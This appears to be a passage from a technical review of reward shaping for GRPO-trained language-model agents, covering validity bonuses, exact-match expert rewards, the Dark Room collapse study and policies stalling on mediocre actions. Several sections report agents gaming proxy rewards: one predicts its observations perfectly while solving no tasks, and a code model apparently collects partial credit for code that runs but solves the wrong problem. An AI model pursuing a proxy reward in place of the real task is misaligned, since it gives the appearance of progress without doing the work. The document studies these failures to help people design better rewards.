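A good action that the expert didn't take earns only 0.1, as with the campfire in ScienceWorld. Some of these actions are exactly as good as the expert's. For example, *RewardFlow* (2026) reprints the opening description of an ALFWorld kitchen with ten cabinets. Suppose the agent is looking for a mug that could be in any of them, and the expert went to cabinet 3. The agent earns 1 for going there but only 0.1 for going to cabinet 7, the same as for checking the inventory, although nothing it has seen makes cabinet 3 a better guess.

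These two actions could also form a training pair. If four of the eight responses pick cabinet 3 and four pick cabinet 7, their advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same without the 0.1 bonus, so the bonus doesn't stop training from discouraging the equally good choice. If the expert picks cabinets at random, such updates should mostly cancel out over many examples and add only noise. But if the expert has a habit, such as starting with the lowest number, the model learns it. That habit is harmless when the mug could be anywhere, but the model would learn a wasteful habit the same way.

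Using only successful demonstrations may make this worse. An expert that happens to open the right cabinet early is more likely to finish within the step limit, so lucky guesses are overrepresented in the training data. The grader then scores these guesses as correct, even though the model's observations don't show where the mug is.

Even if the expert is perfect, requiring an exact match with its actions can penalize an agent for an equally good choice. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a set of web tasks, each with a reference solution that uses as few steps as possible, but a task can have other solutions of the same length. For example, an agent that has to add two products to a basket can often start with either one, and an exact match would mark one of the two orders as suboptimal.

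Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call this kind of reward *partially verifiable*. They study agents that operate phones and websites, where several buttons may lead to the same goal. Write $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ for all actions that correctly advance the task in state $s$, and $\tilde r(s,a)$ for a reward that is 1 if action $a$ matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Then

$$
\tilde r(s,a)=1\;\Rightarrow\; a\in\mathcal{A}^*(s),
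\qquad\text{but}\qquad
\tilde r(s,a)=0\;\not\Rightarrow\; a\notin\mathcal{A}^*(s).
$$

A match is thus reliable evidence of a good action, but a mismatch is only weak evidence of a bad one. If a model starts going to cabinet 7 where it used to go to cabinet 3, its matching score falls even though it acts no worse. The validity bonus resolves only part of this ambiguity, by distinguishing impossible actions from valid ones.

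Yang, Wu and colleagues weaken the updates that push the model away from unmatched actions and penalize it for drifting too far from the starting model. Both measures limit the damage from wrongly graded answers, and the team found that the drift penalty made matching scores a better guide to success in real use. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero in all their experiments.

The argument for exact matching is that experts usually act better than the initial policy, which is plausible for these models. Feng and colleagues report success rates between 86% and 91% for their ALFWorld agents, depending on model size and training variant, far above either untrained model. When the expert and the initial policy disagree, the expert is more likely to be right, and training can tolerate some wrong labels as long as most are correct.

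The model's accuracy of 86.5% on held-out ALFWorld pairs suggests that no more than about 27% of the pairs are ties. On a true tie, the model should match the expert only half the time, unless it has learned the expert's habits. If all its errors were on ties, the 13.5% of pairs it gets wrong would therefore be half of the ties. The real share may be much lower, because some of the errors are surely on pairs that aren't ties.

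This defence compares averages, but the grading is only accurate if the expert is right in each state. A successful demonstration can contain detours, and in those states a better alternative from the model gets 0.1 while the detour gets 1. The defence also weakens as training goes on, because a policy that has become better than its expert will more often choose a better action than the expert's. With ACT, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 96% of the tasks in familiar rooms, more than the agents that could have supplied its demonstrations.

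One remedy, used by Yuan and colleagues, is to sample three actions from the expert in each state and give at least the full reward to a response that matches any of them. If the expert chooses cabinet 3 twice and cabinet 7 once, going to cabinet 3 earns 1.25 and going to cabinet 7 earns 1. This requires an expert that is available during training, so it wouldn't work with WebShop's recorded shoppers. It also can't correct an expert that makes the same mistake every time.

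In *PRO-CUA*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much improvement is lost when an agent is rewarded only for exactly matching the recorded action. They trained a web agent on states from successful attempts, rewarding it either for an exact match or when a second model judged that the action made progress. The agent's success rate rose from 27.5% to 34.7% with exact matching, and to between 36.6% and 36.8% with the judge. Exact matching thus achieved more than three quarters of the judge's improvement, even though it graded some good actions as failures.

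## Does the size of the bonus matter?

Under GRPO, adding a validity bonus matters a lot in an all-fail group, where it has the most to contribute, but its size matters very little. A bonus of 0.01 has almost exactly the same effect there as the 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used in ACT. This is because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which brings the differences within any group to the same scale.

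### Three groups of eight

The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight responses. "Valid" here means an admissible action other than the expert's. Every response has the required tags.

| Responses in the group | No bonus | Bonus of 0.01 | Bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 expert, 6 valid | expert +1.73, valid −0.58 | expert +1.73, valid −0.58 | expert +1.73, valid −0.58 |
| 6 valid, 2 invalid | all 0 | valid +0.58, invalid −1.73 | valid +0.58, invalid −1.73 |
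| 1 expert, 5 valid, 2 invalid | expert +2.65, valid −0.38, invalid −0.38 | expert +2.65, valid −0.37, invalid −0.40 | expert +2.62, valid −0.28, invalid −0.60 |

In the first group, a bonus of 0.1 narrows the gap between the two kinds of response from 1 to 0.9, but the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion, so the advantages stay the same. Whenever a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend on how many responses earned each one, not on the size of the rewards.

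The second group also has only two distinct rewards, but without the bonus all its rewards would be the same. With a bonus of 0.1, the mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.043. With a bonus of 0.01, both are ten times smaller. An invalid response gets −1.73 with either bonus, which is as far from zero as an expert response in the first group. A reward difference of 0.01 therefore has as much effect on training as the difference between success and failure.

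The size of the bonus starts to matter when all three levels occur in the same group. The single success in the third group raises the mean to 0.19, so the valid responses are below average and training makes them less likely. The bonus only determines how much less they are penalized than the invalid ones. A bonus as large as 0.5 would give the valid responses +0.21, and training would encourage them along with the success.

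With $k$ expert and $j$ invalid responses in the group, the valid ones get a positive advantage only if

$$
b>\frac{k}{k+j}.
$$

In a group of eight with at least one expert and one valid response, the right-hand side is never below 1/7, or about 0.14, so a bonus of 0.1 is always too small to reward settling for a valid action when a better one is in the group. In a group of sixteen, which Liu and colleagues used for Qwen3-4B, it can fall to 1/15, and then 0.1 is enough. (A policy can stall on mediocre actions for other reasons, even when it learns from exact averages instead of small samples.)

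A single badly formatted response also makes the size of the bonus matter. Suppose an all-fail group has five valid responses, two invalid ones and one without tags, which earns −0.5. With a bonus of 0.1, the valid responses get an advantage of +0.52 and the invalid ones 0. With a bonus of 0.01, they get +0.39 and +0.34, so training reinforces both almost equally. The size cancels only when the bonus accounts for nearly all of the spread in the group's rewards.

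### Why the size cancels

Let $v_i$ be 1 if response $i$ in an all-fail group is valid and 0 if it is not, with mean $\bar v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$. Its reward is $b v_i$, and its advantage is

$$
A_i=\frac{b(v_i-\bar v)}{b\,\sigma_v+\epsilon}=\frac{v_i-\bar v}{\sigma_v+\epsilon/b},
$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. As long as $b$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, it drops out. A common value of $\epsilon$ is one millionth. Even a bonus of one millionth would then give the second group in the table about 30% of its full advantages.

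Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same formula for a mathematics model. Their model earned 1 for agreeing with the most common answer in its group and −1 for disagreeing, adjusted by at most 0.05 based on statistics of its confidence at each word. When all the answers agreed, only this small term differed between them, and GRPO scaled the differences up to full size. This did no visible harm, and with one version of the term, the model's average score on four benchmarks was 2.08 points higher than with the same training without it. Amplifying a tiny reward can be useful if the reward favours something worth learning.

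A common objection to the division is that it also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt has a lower bound that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy but had little effect on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong grading. The objection therefore matters little in ALFWorld or chess, where validity checks are exact, and more in Jericho, whose lists contain mistakes. A smaller bonus would not make those mistakes less harmful, because a wrong verdict shifts a reward by $b$ and the spread is also proportional to $b$.

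### Leaving out the division

The obvious way to make the size of the bonus matter again is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe this mean-only normalization as the essential difference between GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO.

In the all-fail group with six valid and two invalid responses, a bonus of 0.1 now gives advantages of +0.025 and −0.075. A bonus of 0.01 gives +0.0025 and −0.0075. In the group with two expert and six valid responses, a bonus of 0.1 gives advantages of +0.675 and −0.225, nine times as large as those in the all-fail group. With the division, the two groups had equally large advantages.

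Bay and Yearick's analysis of right-or-wrong rewards shows what this does to the update. Write $\Delta$ for the direction that makes valid responses more likely and invalid ones less likely. Applied to an all-fail group, their result gives

$$
g_{\text{GRPO}}=\sigma_v\,\Delta,\qquad g_{\text{mean-only}}=b\,\sigma_v^2\,\Delta .
$$

Only the second contains $b$. It also contains the square of the spread, so when the reward is for success, mean-only normalization gives less weight than GRPO to rare successes on hard tasks. A group with one success in eight gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% under mean-only normalization. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, performance on the hardest prompts improved under GRPO but stalled under the mean-only version.

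### The Dark Room study

The best evidence of what an amplified small reward can do to a text agent comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, published in July. Wang trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, mainly on ALFWorld. Completing a task earned 10 points. At every step the agent also had to predict what it would observe next, such as its location and whether a container would be open. Software scored the prediction between 0 and 1 against the real observation. If $\Phi_t$ is the score at step $t$, the extra reward was

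$$
r_t=\lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad \lambda=0.1 .
$$

Over an episode these differences add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$, because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. The total can't exceed 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success, so in theory the bonus looks very safe.

The 4B model's success rate rose to 34% by step 25 of training, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By the end, the agent predicted its observations perfectly but used all 50 steps of every episode without solving any tasks. An otherwise similar run without the prediction reward ended at about 50%. The 1.7B and 8B models collapsed too. The title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to minimize surprise don't find a dark room and stay in it.

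Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7B model next to a healthy one. The collapsed agent solved nothing. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. But only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%, so it would score much better on a validity check.

Wang's explanation uses the same algebra as above. Suppose every attempt in a group fails. The return of attempt $i$ is then $C+\lambda s_i-p_i$, where $C$ is the same for all, $s_i$ is the total change in the prediction score and $p_i$ is the total penalty for invalid actions. The advantage is

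$$
A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)-(p_i-\bar p)}{\sigma_{\lambda s-p}+\epsilon}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}
$$

when the prediction term dominates the spread. The coefficient $\lambda$ has disappeared. If the penalties dominate, the result doesn't contain $\lambda$ either. It matters only when the two terms are of similar size, much as the validity bonus mattered again when one response lacked its tags.

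A sweep over a tenfold range of coefficients bore this out.

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Size of advantages in all-fail groups | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1% |

These advantages are larger than any possible in a group of eight because the software pooled the individual steps of four attempts, up to 200 in all. A step in a pool that large can be as many as 14 standard deviations from the mean. The limit on the episode total gave no protection because, with the steps pooled, GRPO divided by the spread of the step rewards, which kept fluctuating even though their sum stayed small.

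The collapse then reinforced itself. As the agent succeeded less often, more groups were all-fail, and the prediction reward had more influence on training. In a run with groups of eight attempts, the share of all-fail groups rose to 100% and stayed there.

Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised the 4B model's final success rate from 1% to 51.6%. A run with the same change but no prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the reward no longer hurt performance but didn't improve it either. The same change raised a WebShop agent from 1.0% to 59.4%, close to its baseline of 60.4%.

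Results from other training methods suggest the same cause. Feng and colleagues' method, which adds comparisons between actions taken from the same state but still divides by the spread within a group, also collapsed. Three methods that don't divide by that spread did not collapse, though Wang ran each of them with the prediction reward only once. One of the three, REINFORCE++, divides by the spread of the whole training batch, so the problem seems to come from small groups that contain only trivial differences rather than from rescaling itself.

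### Would a validity bonus cause the same collapse?

None of these runs rewarded valid actions, so the study doesn't show that a validity bonus is dangerous. Its baselines suggest that it isn't. They all subtracted 0.1 for an invalid action, used the same normalization and went through the same early period of frequent failure, yet none collapsed. When every attempt in a group fails, subtracting 0.1 from invalid actions creates the same reward gap as adding 0.1 to valid ones, and GRPO uses only the gaps. The baselines are therefore much closer to a test of the validity bonus than the prediction reward is. But Wang had no baseline without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty helped.

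According to Wang, a reward does harm if it keeps varying within groups while successes are too rare to outweigh it. The prediction reward kept varying almost to the end, because scores rose and fell as the agent moved through the house. A validity reward should stop varying once every action is valid, and it then has no effect in a group where every attempt fails.

The invalid-action rates from Wang's replay give an idea of how quickly this could happen. If 17.3% of actions are invalid and responses are independent, about 78% of single-decision groups of eight contain both valid and invalid responses. At 0.5%, only about 4% do. Pooling whole episodes preserves the signal for longer, since 63% of pools of 200 steps would still contain an invalid action at 0.5%. If there is exactly one, it gets an advantage of about −14 and each of the 199 valid steps gets +0.07, so training strongly discourages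 the rare mistake but barely reinforces any particular valid action.

This argument assumes that the agent can learn to avoid invalid actions without giving up useful ones. It may fail where validity depends on hidden facts, such as whether a chest is locked. The signal then keeps varying as long as the agent keeps trying to open chests, and in groups where every attempt fails the task, it favours `look` over `open chest`. An agent that learned this preference would stop trying to open chests and keep to actions that are always valid, much as an agent that minimises surprise would stay in a dark room.

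Wang also found that variation in the reward doesn't cause a complete collapse by itself. A run with random rewards of matching variance ended at 23.4%, far below the baseline, but the agent never got stuck at zero. Wang concludes that a complete collapse also requires the agent to be able to control the reward. The agent can control validity, since `look` is nearly always accepted, so a validity bonus could avoid this collapse only if its variation died out.

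It is hard to predict which rewards will become constant. Wang expected a reward for improvements in prediction accuracy to be safe, because improvements should end once the agent has mastered prediction. Average accuracy levelled off at 0.92, but individual scores kept fluctuating, and the agent solved 32.1% of 140 test tasks, compared with an average of 44.1% for the baselines. A reward for the agent's stated confidence became constant almost at once and caused no collapse. That agent scored 38.6% on the same test, a shortfall from the baselines that could be due to chance. Anyone using a validity bonus should therefore record how many all-fail groups still contain both valid and invalid actions, rather than assume that the number will fall.

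### What a designer can change

Wang tried several remedies on the 4B model in ALFWorld. Each training figure below is the mean of the last six checks, each of 32 episodes. The test used 140 tasks in rooms seen during training.

| Run | End of training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward, usual GRPO | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, usual GRPO | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, mean-only normalization | 51.6% | 52.9% |
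| No prediction reward, mean-only normalization | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups skipped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, separate normalization (two runs) | 31.2%, 42.2% | 27.9%, 32.1% |
| Prediction reward, withdrawn early | 40.1% | not reported |
| Prediction reward, withdrawn slowly | 0.0% | not reported |

The gap between the runs that collapsed and those that didn't is far too large to be chance, but the ranking of the runs that didn't collapse is much less certain. Most rows report a single run, the test's margin of error is about ±8 points, and three baselines that differed only in random seed scored between 40.7% and 48.6%.

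**Mean-only normalization** did best, and it is the only remedy here that makes the size of the bonus matter in all-fail groups. But it can also make a small reward too weak to learn from. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted answers from about 5% to 76%. With mean-only normalization, the share averaged 0% over five runs, even though the model learned to choose tools almost as well. They attribute this to unstable training. The format reward's much smaller range may also have contributed, and a validity bonus of 0.1 would be similarly small next to a success reward of 1.

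**Separate normalization**, which Liu, Dong and colleagues propose, normalizes each kind of reward with its own mean and standard deviation, then adds the resulting advantages. In the tool-calling experiment it beat ordinary GRPO on correctness (32.8% against 30.2%) and format (80.7% against 76.3%). Any weight has to be applied after normalization, because normalization cancels a weight applied before it. With a weight of 0.1, in the all-fail group of six valid and two invalid responses, each valid response would get an advantage of +0.058 and each invalid one −0.173, before a final rescaling across the batch.

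ACT's reward would need a small change first. Its admissibility term gives no reward for the expert's action, so on its own it scores that action the same as an invalid one. A separate validity term would have to reward every valid action, including the expert's.

Wang's version, which limited the prediction reward's contribution to 0.1, prevented collapse but scored below the matching baselines on the test in both runs. Separate normalization still stretches tiny differences to a fixed size, though a smaller one. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) penalizes a model that handles images and text slightly for unnecessary looks at an image. It avoids the stretching by normalizing the success reward as usual but only subtracting the mean from the penalty, so one extra unnecessary look lowers the advantage by exactly the penalty for that look. The same method could work for a validity bonus, keeping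 GRPO's extra weight on rare successes and leaving the bonus at the size the designer chose.

Skipping all-fail groups prevented collapse in Wang's run, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each update. It makes little sense with a validity bonus, because the bonus supplies a signal in these groups that would otherwise be missing. Designers who skip uninformative groups for efficiency should also check what their filter measures. DAPO, in Bay and Yearick's account, discards groups whose rewards are all equal. With a validity bonus, an all-fail group that contains both valid and invalid responses has unequal rewards, so the filter keeps it.

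**Withdrawing the reward early** worked when Wang reduced it to zero while the agent was still improving. Reducing it slowly didn't help, and the decline began when the coefficient had fallen only to about 0.068. This is expected from the cancellation, because shrinking the coefficient changes very little in an all-fail group until it is practically zero. Lowering a validity bonus gradually from 0.1 to 0.01 would also do almost nothing in such a group, so a designer might as well switch it off all at once, once most actions are valid.

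Timing matters because Wang found no way to revive a collapsed agent. In one run, Wang removed the division by the standard deviation 70 steps after the success rate first hit zero. The advantages shrank from a range of 5 to 9 to about 0.1, but the agent failed every validation task over the next 50 steps. Every attempt was failing and every prediction was correct, so the agent could learn almost nothing from the rewards.

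## When does a policy settle for merely valid actions?

A validity bonus can slow a policy's learning when the policy takes one valid but useless action much more often than the best one. The best action still earns the most, so a policy that maximized its average reward would always choose it. But training changes the policy in small steps, and the early steps can lead towards the more frequent action instead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., April 2026) proves that this detour can last arbitrarily long.

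### Probability times advantage

A language model gives every possible output a score called a *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one logit therefore makes that output more likely and all the others less likely. Write $\pi(a)$ for the probability of action $a$, $V$ for the policy's average reward and $A(a)=r(a)-V$ for the action's advantage. In the simplest case, the logit $z(a)$ changes during training at the rate

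$$
\frac{dz(a)}{dt}=\pi(a)\,A(a).
$$

An excellent action has a large advantage, but its logit grows slowly if the policy almost never picks it. The logit of a common action with a slightly positive advantage can easily grow faster.

A mediocre action can only have a positive advantage if there are worse actions to pull the average down, as Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, point out. With a validity bonus, the worse actions are the invalid ones. If the best action has probability $\pi_*$ and the invalid actions have a total probability of $\pi_{\text{inv}}$, the advantage of any other valid action works out as

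$$
A_{\text{valid}}=b\,\pi_{\text{inv}}-(1-b)\,\pi_* .
$$

This is positive only if $b>\pi_*/(\pi_*+\pi_{\text{inv}})$, which is the earlier condition for a GRPO group with probabilities in place of counts. A bonus of 0.1 is too small to meet that earlier condition in any group of eight that contains a success. But if the policy picks the best action 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

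At least in this simple case, a bonus of 0.1 for merely valid actions can't shift a policy toward them if the policy already picks the best action more than 10% of the time. The average reward is then above 0.1, so an action that earns 0.1 is below average.

### One common alternative or twenty rare ones

Suppose the policy picks the best action 1% of the time, other valid actions 59% of the time and invalid actions 40% of the time. There are forty invalid actions, all equally likely.

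With a bonus of 0.1, the average reward is 0.01 + 0.059 = 0.069. The best action has an advantage of 0.931, and every other valid action has an advantage of 0.031. If `inventory` alone accounts for the 59%, its logit grows at a rate of 0.59 × 0.031 ≈ 0.018. This is about twice the rate for the best action, 0.01 × 0.931 ≈ 0.009, even though the advantage of `inventory` is only one thirtieth as large.

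The table gives the starting rates for three bonuses. The last column is the relative change in the best action's probability per unit of training time, which also depends on how fast the other logits grow.

| Bonus | Other valid actions | Logit growth, best action | Logit growth, each other valid action | Best action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one at 59% | +0.0099 | −0.0059 | +1.3% |
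| 0.1 | one at 59% | +0.0093 | +0.0183 | −0.1% |
| 0.5 | one at 59% | +0.0070 | +0.115 | −6.0% |
| 0 | twenty at 2.95% | +0.0099 | −0.0003 | +1.0% |
| 0.1 | twenty at 2.95% | +0.0093 | +0.0009 | +0.9% |
| 0.5 | twenty at 2.95% | +0.0070 | +0.0058 | +0.5% |

The best action gains probability under every bonus, even 0.5, when there are twenty alternatives, but loses probability under both positive bonuses when there is one dominant alternative. The share of valid commands doesn't show this difference, because the policy produces valid commands 60% of the time in all six rows.

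With a partial credit of 0.1, the loss is small and temporary. `inventory` has a positive advantage only while invalid actions are more than nine times as likely as the best action. They start forty times as likely, but their probability falls by about 1.1% per unit of time while the best action's probability barely changes. With a credit of 0.5, `inventory` keeps its positive advantage until invalid actions are no more likely than the best action. That takes far longer because both probabilities initially fall at similar rates, 7.0% per unit of time for invalid actions and 6.0% for the best action.

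The average reward rises throughout training. Shang and colleagues note that it can't fall when training follows the exact gradient, so the reward curve wouldn't show that the best action was disappearing from the policy. A designer needs to track success separately.

The small bonus is riskier in practice than the table suggests. When twenty alternatives all have a positive advantage, one that gains probability through chance sampling then grows faster, so a spread-out policy can become concentrated. GRPO also rescales small rewards, so with a bonus of 0.1 and groups of eight, the logit of a dominant `inventory` would grow roughly 15 times as fast as the best action's. That is about the same ratio as a bonus of 0.5 gives in the table.

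### The theorem

Shang and colleagues prove how long the delay can be under these assumptions:

- The policy makes a single decision, always from the same prompt.
- It is a *linear softmax* policy. Each output $y$ has a fixed list of numbers $\phi(y)$, called its features, and its logit is the inner product of $\phi(y)$ with the trained parameters.
- The features of different outputs are unrelated (orthonormal), so raising one logit leaves the others unchanged.
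- Training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, with no sampling error.
- There is one best output $y_*$, one mediocre output $y_{\text{med}}$, and the rest are equally bad. At the start, $y_{\text{med}}$ is much more likely than $y_*$.

Let $t_{\text{med}}$ be the time training needs to come close to the best reward when $y_{\text{med}}$ earns its mediocre reward. Let $t_0$ be the time it needs when $y_{\text{med}}$ earns no more than the bad outputs. Write $\pi_0(y_*)$ for the starting probability of the best output. Then, for any length of time $T$,

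$$
t_{\text{med}}-t_0\ge T\quad\text{if } \pi_0(y_*) \text{ is small enough.}
$$

$t_{\text{med}}$ is at least proportional to $\pi_0(y_*)^{-14/13}$, whereas $t_0$ is at most proportional to $\pi_0(y_*)^{-1}$. With the mediocre reward, the policy first moves almost all its probability to $y_{\text{med}}$, and the best output, $y_*$, becomes even rarer. Training then becomes very slow, because $y_{\text{med}}$ nearly determines the average reward and so has an advantage close to zero, while the large advantage of $y_*$ is multiplied by a tiny probability.

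A corollary covers the case in which $y_{\text{med}}$ is worthless but the training reward scores it as mediocre, as when an agent gets a validity bonus for `inventory`.

The guarantee is weaker than "arbitrarily long" suggests. The two exponents are so close that the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows tenfold only if the best output becomes ten trillion times rarer. The theorem's conditions are also narrow. For a reward of 0.1, the invalid outputs must have a total probability between 0.5% and 1%, and the best output must start with a probability below about 2 in 100 million. The `inventory` example doesn't meet these conditions, although it uses the same growth equation.

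A policy can stall on a mediocre output under less extreme conditions. In simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the mediocre output a starting probability of 50% and the best one 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy stalled on the mediocre output each time, and stalled longest when the best one started at 5%. When the mediocre output earned the minimum reward, the policy went straight to the best one. Training on samples instead of exact gradients gave similar results. But in the runs that stalled, the best output earned 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and the worst −1. This puts the mediocre output 90% of the way from worst to best, equivalent to a validity bonus of 0.9.

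Earlier work had found the same sensitivity to the starting point. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that began with 94% of its probability on the worst. When the best action started at 5% and the second best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, it moved to the second-best action first and needed more than 7,000 steps to leave it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) named this the "softmax gravity well" in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. They analyzed how slowly a policy escapes the well, and Shang and colleagues added a proof that training can lead a policy into it.

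Mei and Osband give a threshold for escape in the three-action case. Once nearly all the probability is on the valid alternative, the best action gains on it only if

$$
\frac{\pi_*}{\pi_{\text{inv}}}\ge\frac{b}{2(1-b)} .
$$

With a bonus of 0.1, the best action has to be at least 1/18 as likely as an invalid one. That minimum rises to half as likely for a bonus of 0.5 and 4.5 times as likely for 0.9. So a validity bonus of 0.1 is much milder than the mediocre rewards in these simulations, as long as the training method doesn't rescale it.

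Mei and Osband also propose a modified gradient that shrinks the updates from actions that are both rare and worse than average. It escaped the bad starting point much faster than the ordinary gradient. Their guarantee doesn't extend to policies that share parameters between states, as language models do, and they construct a case in which such a policy gets stuck permanently. But in a test with a small neural network that shared parameters, the modified gradient still recovered faster than the ordinary one.

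### The experiment with writing rules

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using GRPO. They added the same two writing rules to each of 4,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and compared two rewards. Under the first, a response received 0.5 for each rule it followed, and under the second, it received 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. The model wrote 96 responses per prompt, far more than the eight that are typical for agents. They repeated this with several pairs of rules.

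| Rules | Starting chances of following each | 0.5 per rule | Reward only for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with a verb; begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet | very different | learned only the verb rule | learned both in about half of the runs, neither in the rest |
| Include exactly 13 numbers; put each word on a new line | similar | learned both | learned both |
| Use every standard punctuation mark; mention seven people from a list | very different | learned both | learned both |
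| Start with a verb; count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7 | very different | learned both | learned neither |

The results for the verb and alphabet rules matched the theory's prediction. Responses that started with a verb were common and earned 0.5, and the model settled for them. Partial credit reliably taught one of the two rules, while rewarding only full success was riskier. It worked when the model happened to produce enough fully correct responses early on, but otherwise the model learned nothing.

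The last pair contains the same easy verb rule, but only partial credit worked, so the starting probabilities alone don't predict the outcome. A policy can still learn a hard rule quickly once that rule earns its own reward, and printing about six fixed numbers is probably easier to learn than writing sentences in alphabetical order.

Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, also sometimes learned only the easier rule under partial credit. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported ones with representative behaviour, so the experiment shows that each outcome can happen but not how often.

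### From writing to choosing actions

The experiment had no interactive environment, so we can only infer from the shared mechanism that an agent would settle for `inventory` as the model settled for starting with a verb. The two cases differ in two important ways. Starting with a verb was half of the task, while checking the inventory is usually not part of putting a cloth in a cabinet. The experiment's partial reward was also 0.5, five times the validity bonus in ACT.

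The theory fits the single-decision setting fairly well, though ACT looks unlikely, on average, to make a policy settle for merely valid actions. A bonus of 0.1 stops being attractive once the model picks the expert's action 10% of the time, and Qwen3-8B picked it in 45% of held-out pairs before training. A weak model that has to find one useful command among dozens, rather than choose between two candidates in the prompt, is at much greater risk.

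Shang and colleagues leave multi-step tasks to future work. These tasks could make the problem worse, because an agent that settles on `look` in the first room never reaches the states where it could learn the later steps.

Code generation is a closer parallel to validity, since code can run without solving the problem. In *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to turn descriptions of planning problems into code for an optimization program. They compared a reward given only for the correct optimum with a staged reward, which gave 0.25 to code that ran and found an optimal solution, even if it solved the wrong problem. The model reached 44.0% accuracy with the first reward and 30.2% with the staged one. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model learned to collect the partial credit, but they didn't test that explanation.

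Partial credit did better in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), where an agent edits code over several steps. Training was steadier when repairs that compiled but were incomplete earned a reward of 0.5 than when only complete repairs earned a reward. When only complete repairs were rewarded, the compilation rate fell from 87.75% to 84.25% and the share of correct repairs fell from 48.0% to 47.5%, though the second drop is too small to mean much.

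The two effects can also occur in the same training run. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4B model on programming puzzles that it could not solve in 128 attempts each. Rewarding only full solutions taught it nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then tried using that reward only as a warm-up before switching to rewarding full solutions. After the warm-up, the model could learn from the full-solution reward, though its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising quickly to nearly 100%.

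### When valid and best actions share features

The simple growth equation assumes that raising one logit leaves the others alone. In a language model, commands share words and internal features, so training on one changes the probability of others. Shang and colleagues' general equation for a linear softmax policy is

$$
\frac{dz(a)}{dt}=\sum_{c}\pi(c)\,A(c)\,\langle\phi(c),\phi(a)\rangle ,
$$

where the inner product $\langle\phi(c),\phi(a)\rangle$ measures how similar two actions are to the policy. If it is positive, an update that favours $c$ also favours $a$.

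When the agent is at the sink in the cloth task, `go to countertop 1` is valid but useless, and `go to cabinet 1` is the best action. Rewarding `go to countertop 1` probably makes `go to` more likely in general, which also helps the agent reach the cabinet. `inventory` shares no words with `go to cabinet 1`, so rewarding it is less likely to help.

Shang and colleagues prove that enough similarity between the mediocre output and the best one can remove the delay. If the two are very similar, partial credit can be necessary. Without it, every update against the mediocre output also lowers the probability of the best one, and the policy may never come to prefer the best. Partial credit stops helping once the average reward exceeds it, because the mediocre output then has a negative advantage and updates against it make the best output less likely too. The best output's own updates then have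 to raise its probability fast enough to overcome this effect.

The features of two outputs can also point in opposite directions, so that making one output more likely makes the other less likely. The policy then stalls for longer, and from some starting points it never reaches the best output, even though the parameters could represent a policy that almost always chooses it.

Training an agent to avoid an invalid action could also discourage a good action that resembles it. For example, `put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1` fails when the agent is at the sink, but it shares `cabinet 1` with the best command, so discouraging it may make the agent less likely to go to the cabinet.

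The theory treats a complete response as one output, but a model that reasons before acting writes many different texts that end in `inventory`, each of them rare. Because these texts share many features, raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the others. The total probability of the final command is therefore probably a more useful quantity than the probability of any single text.

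### What to measure before training

A designer can check for this problem by sampling commands from the initial policy in a few hundred demonstration states, with the same prompt and sampling settings as in training. For each state, the designer should record how often the policy picks the best action ($p$), how often it picks its most common other valid action ($q$), and the average reward $V$ under the planned bonus. With unrelated features and exact averages, the common action outgrows the best one if

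$$
q\,(b-V)>p\,(1-V).
$$

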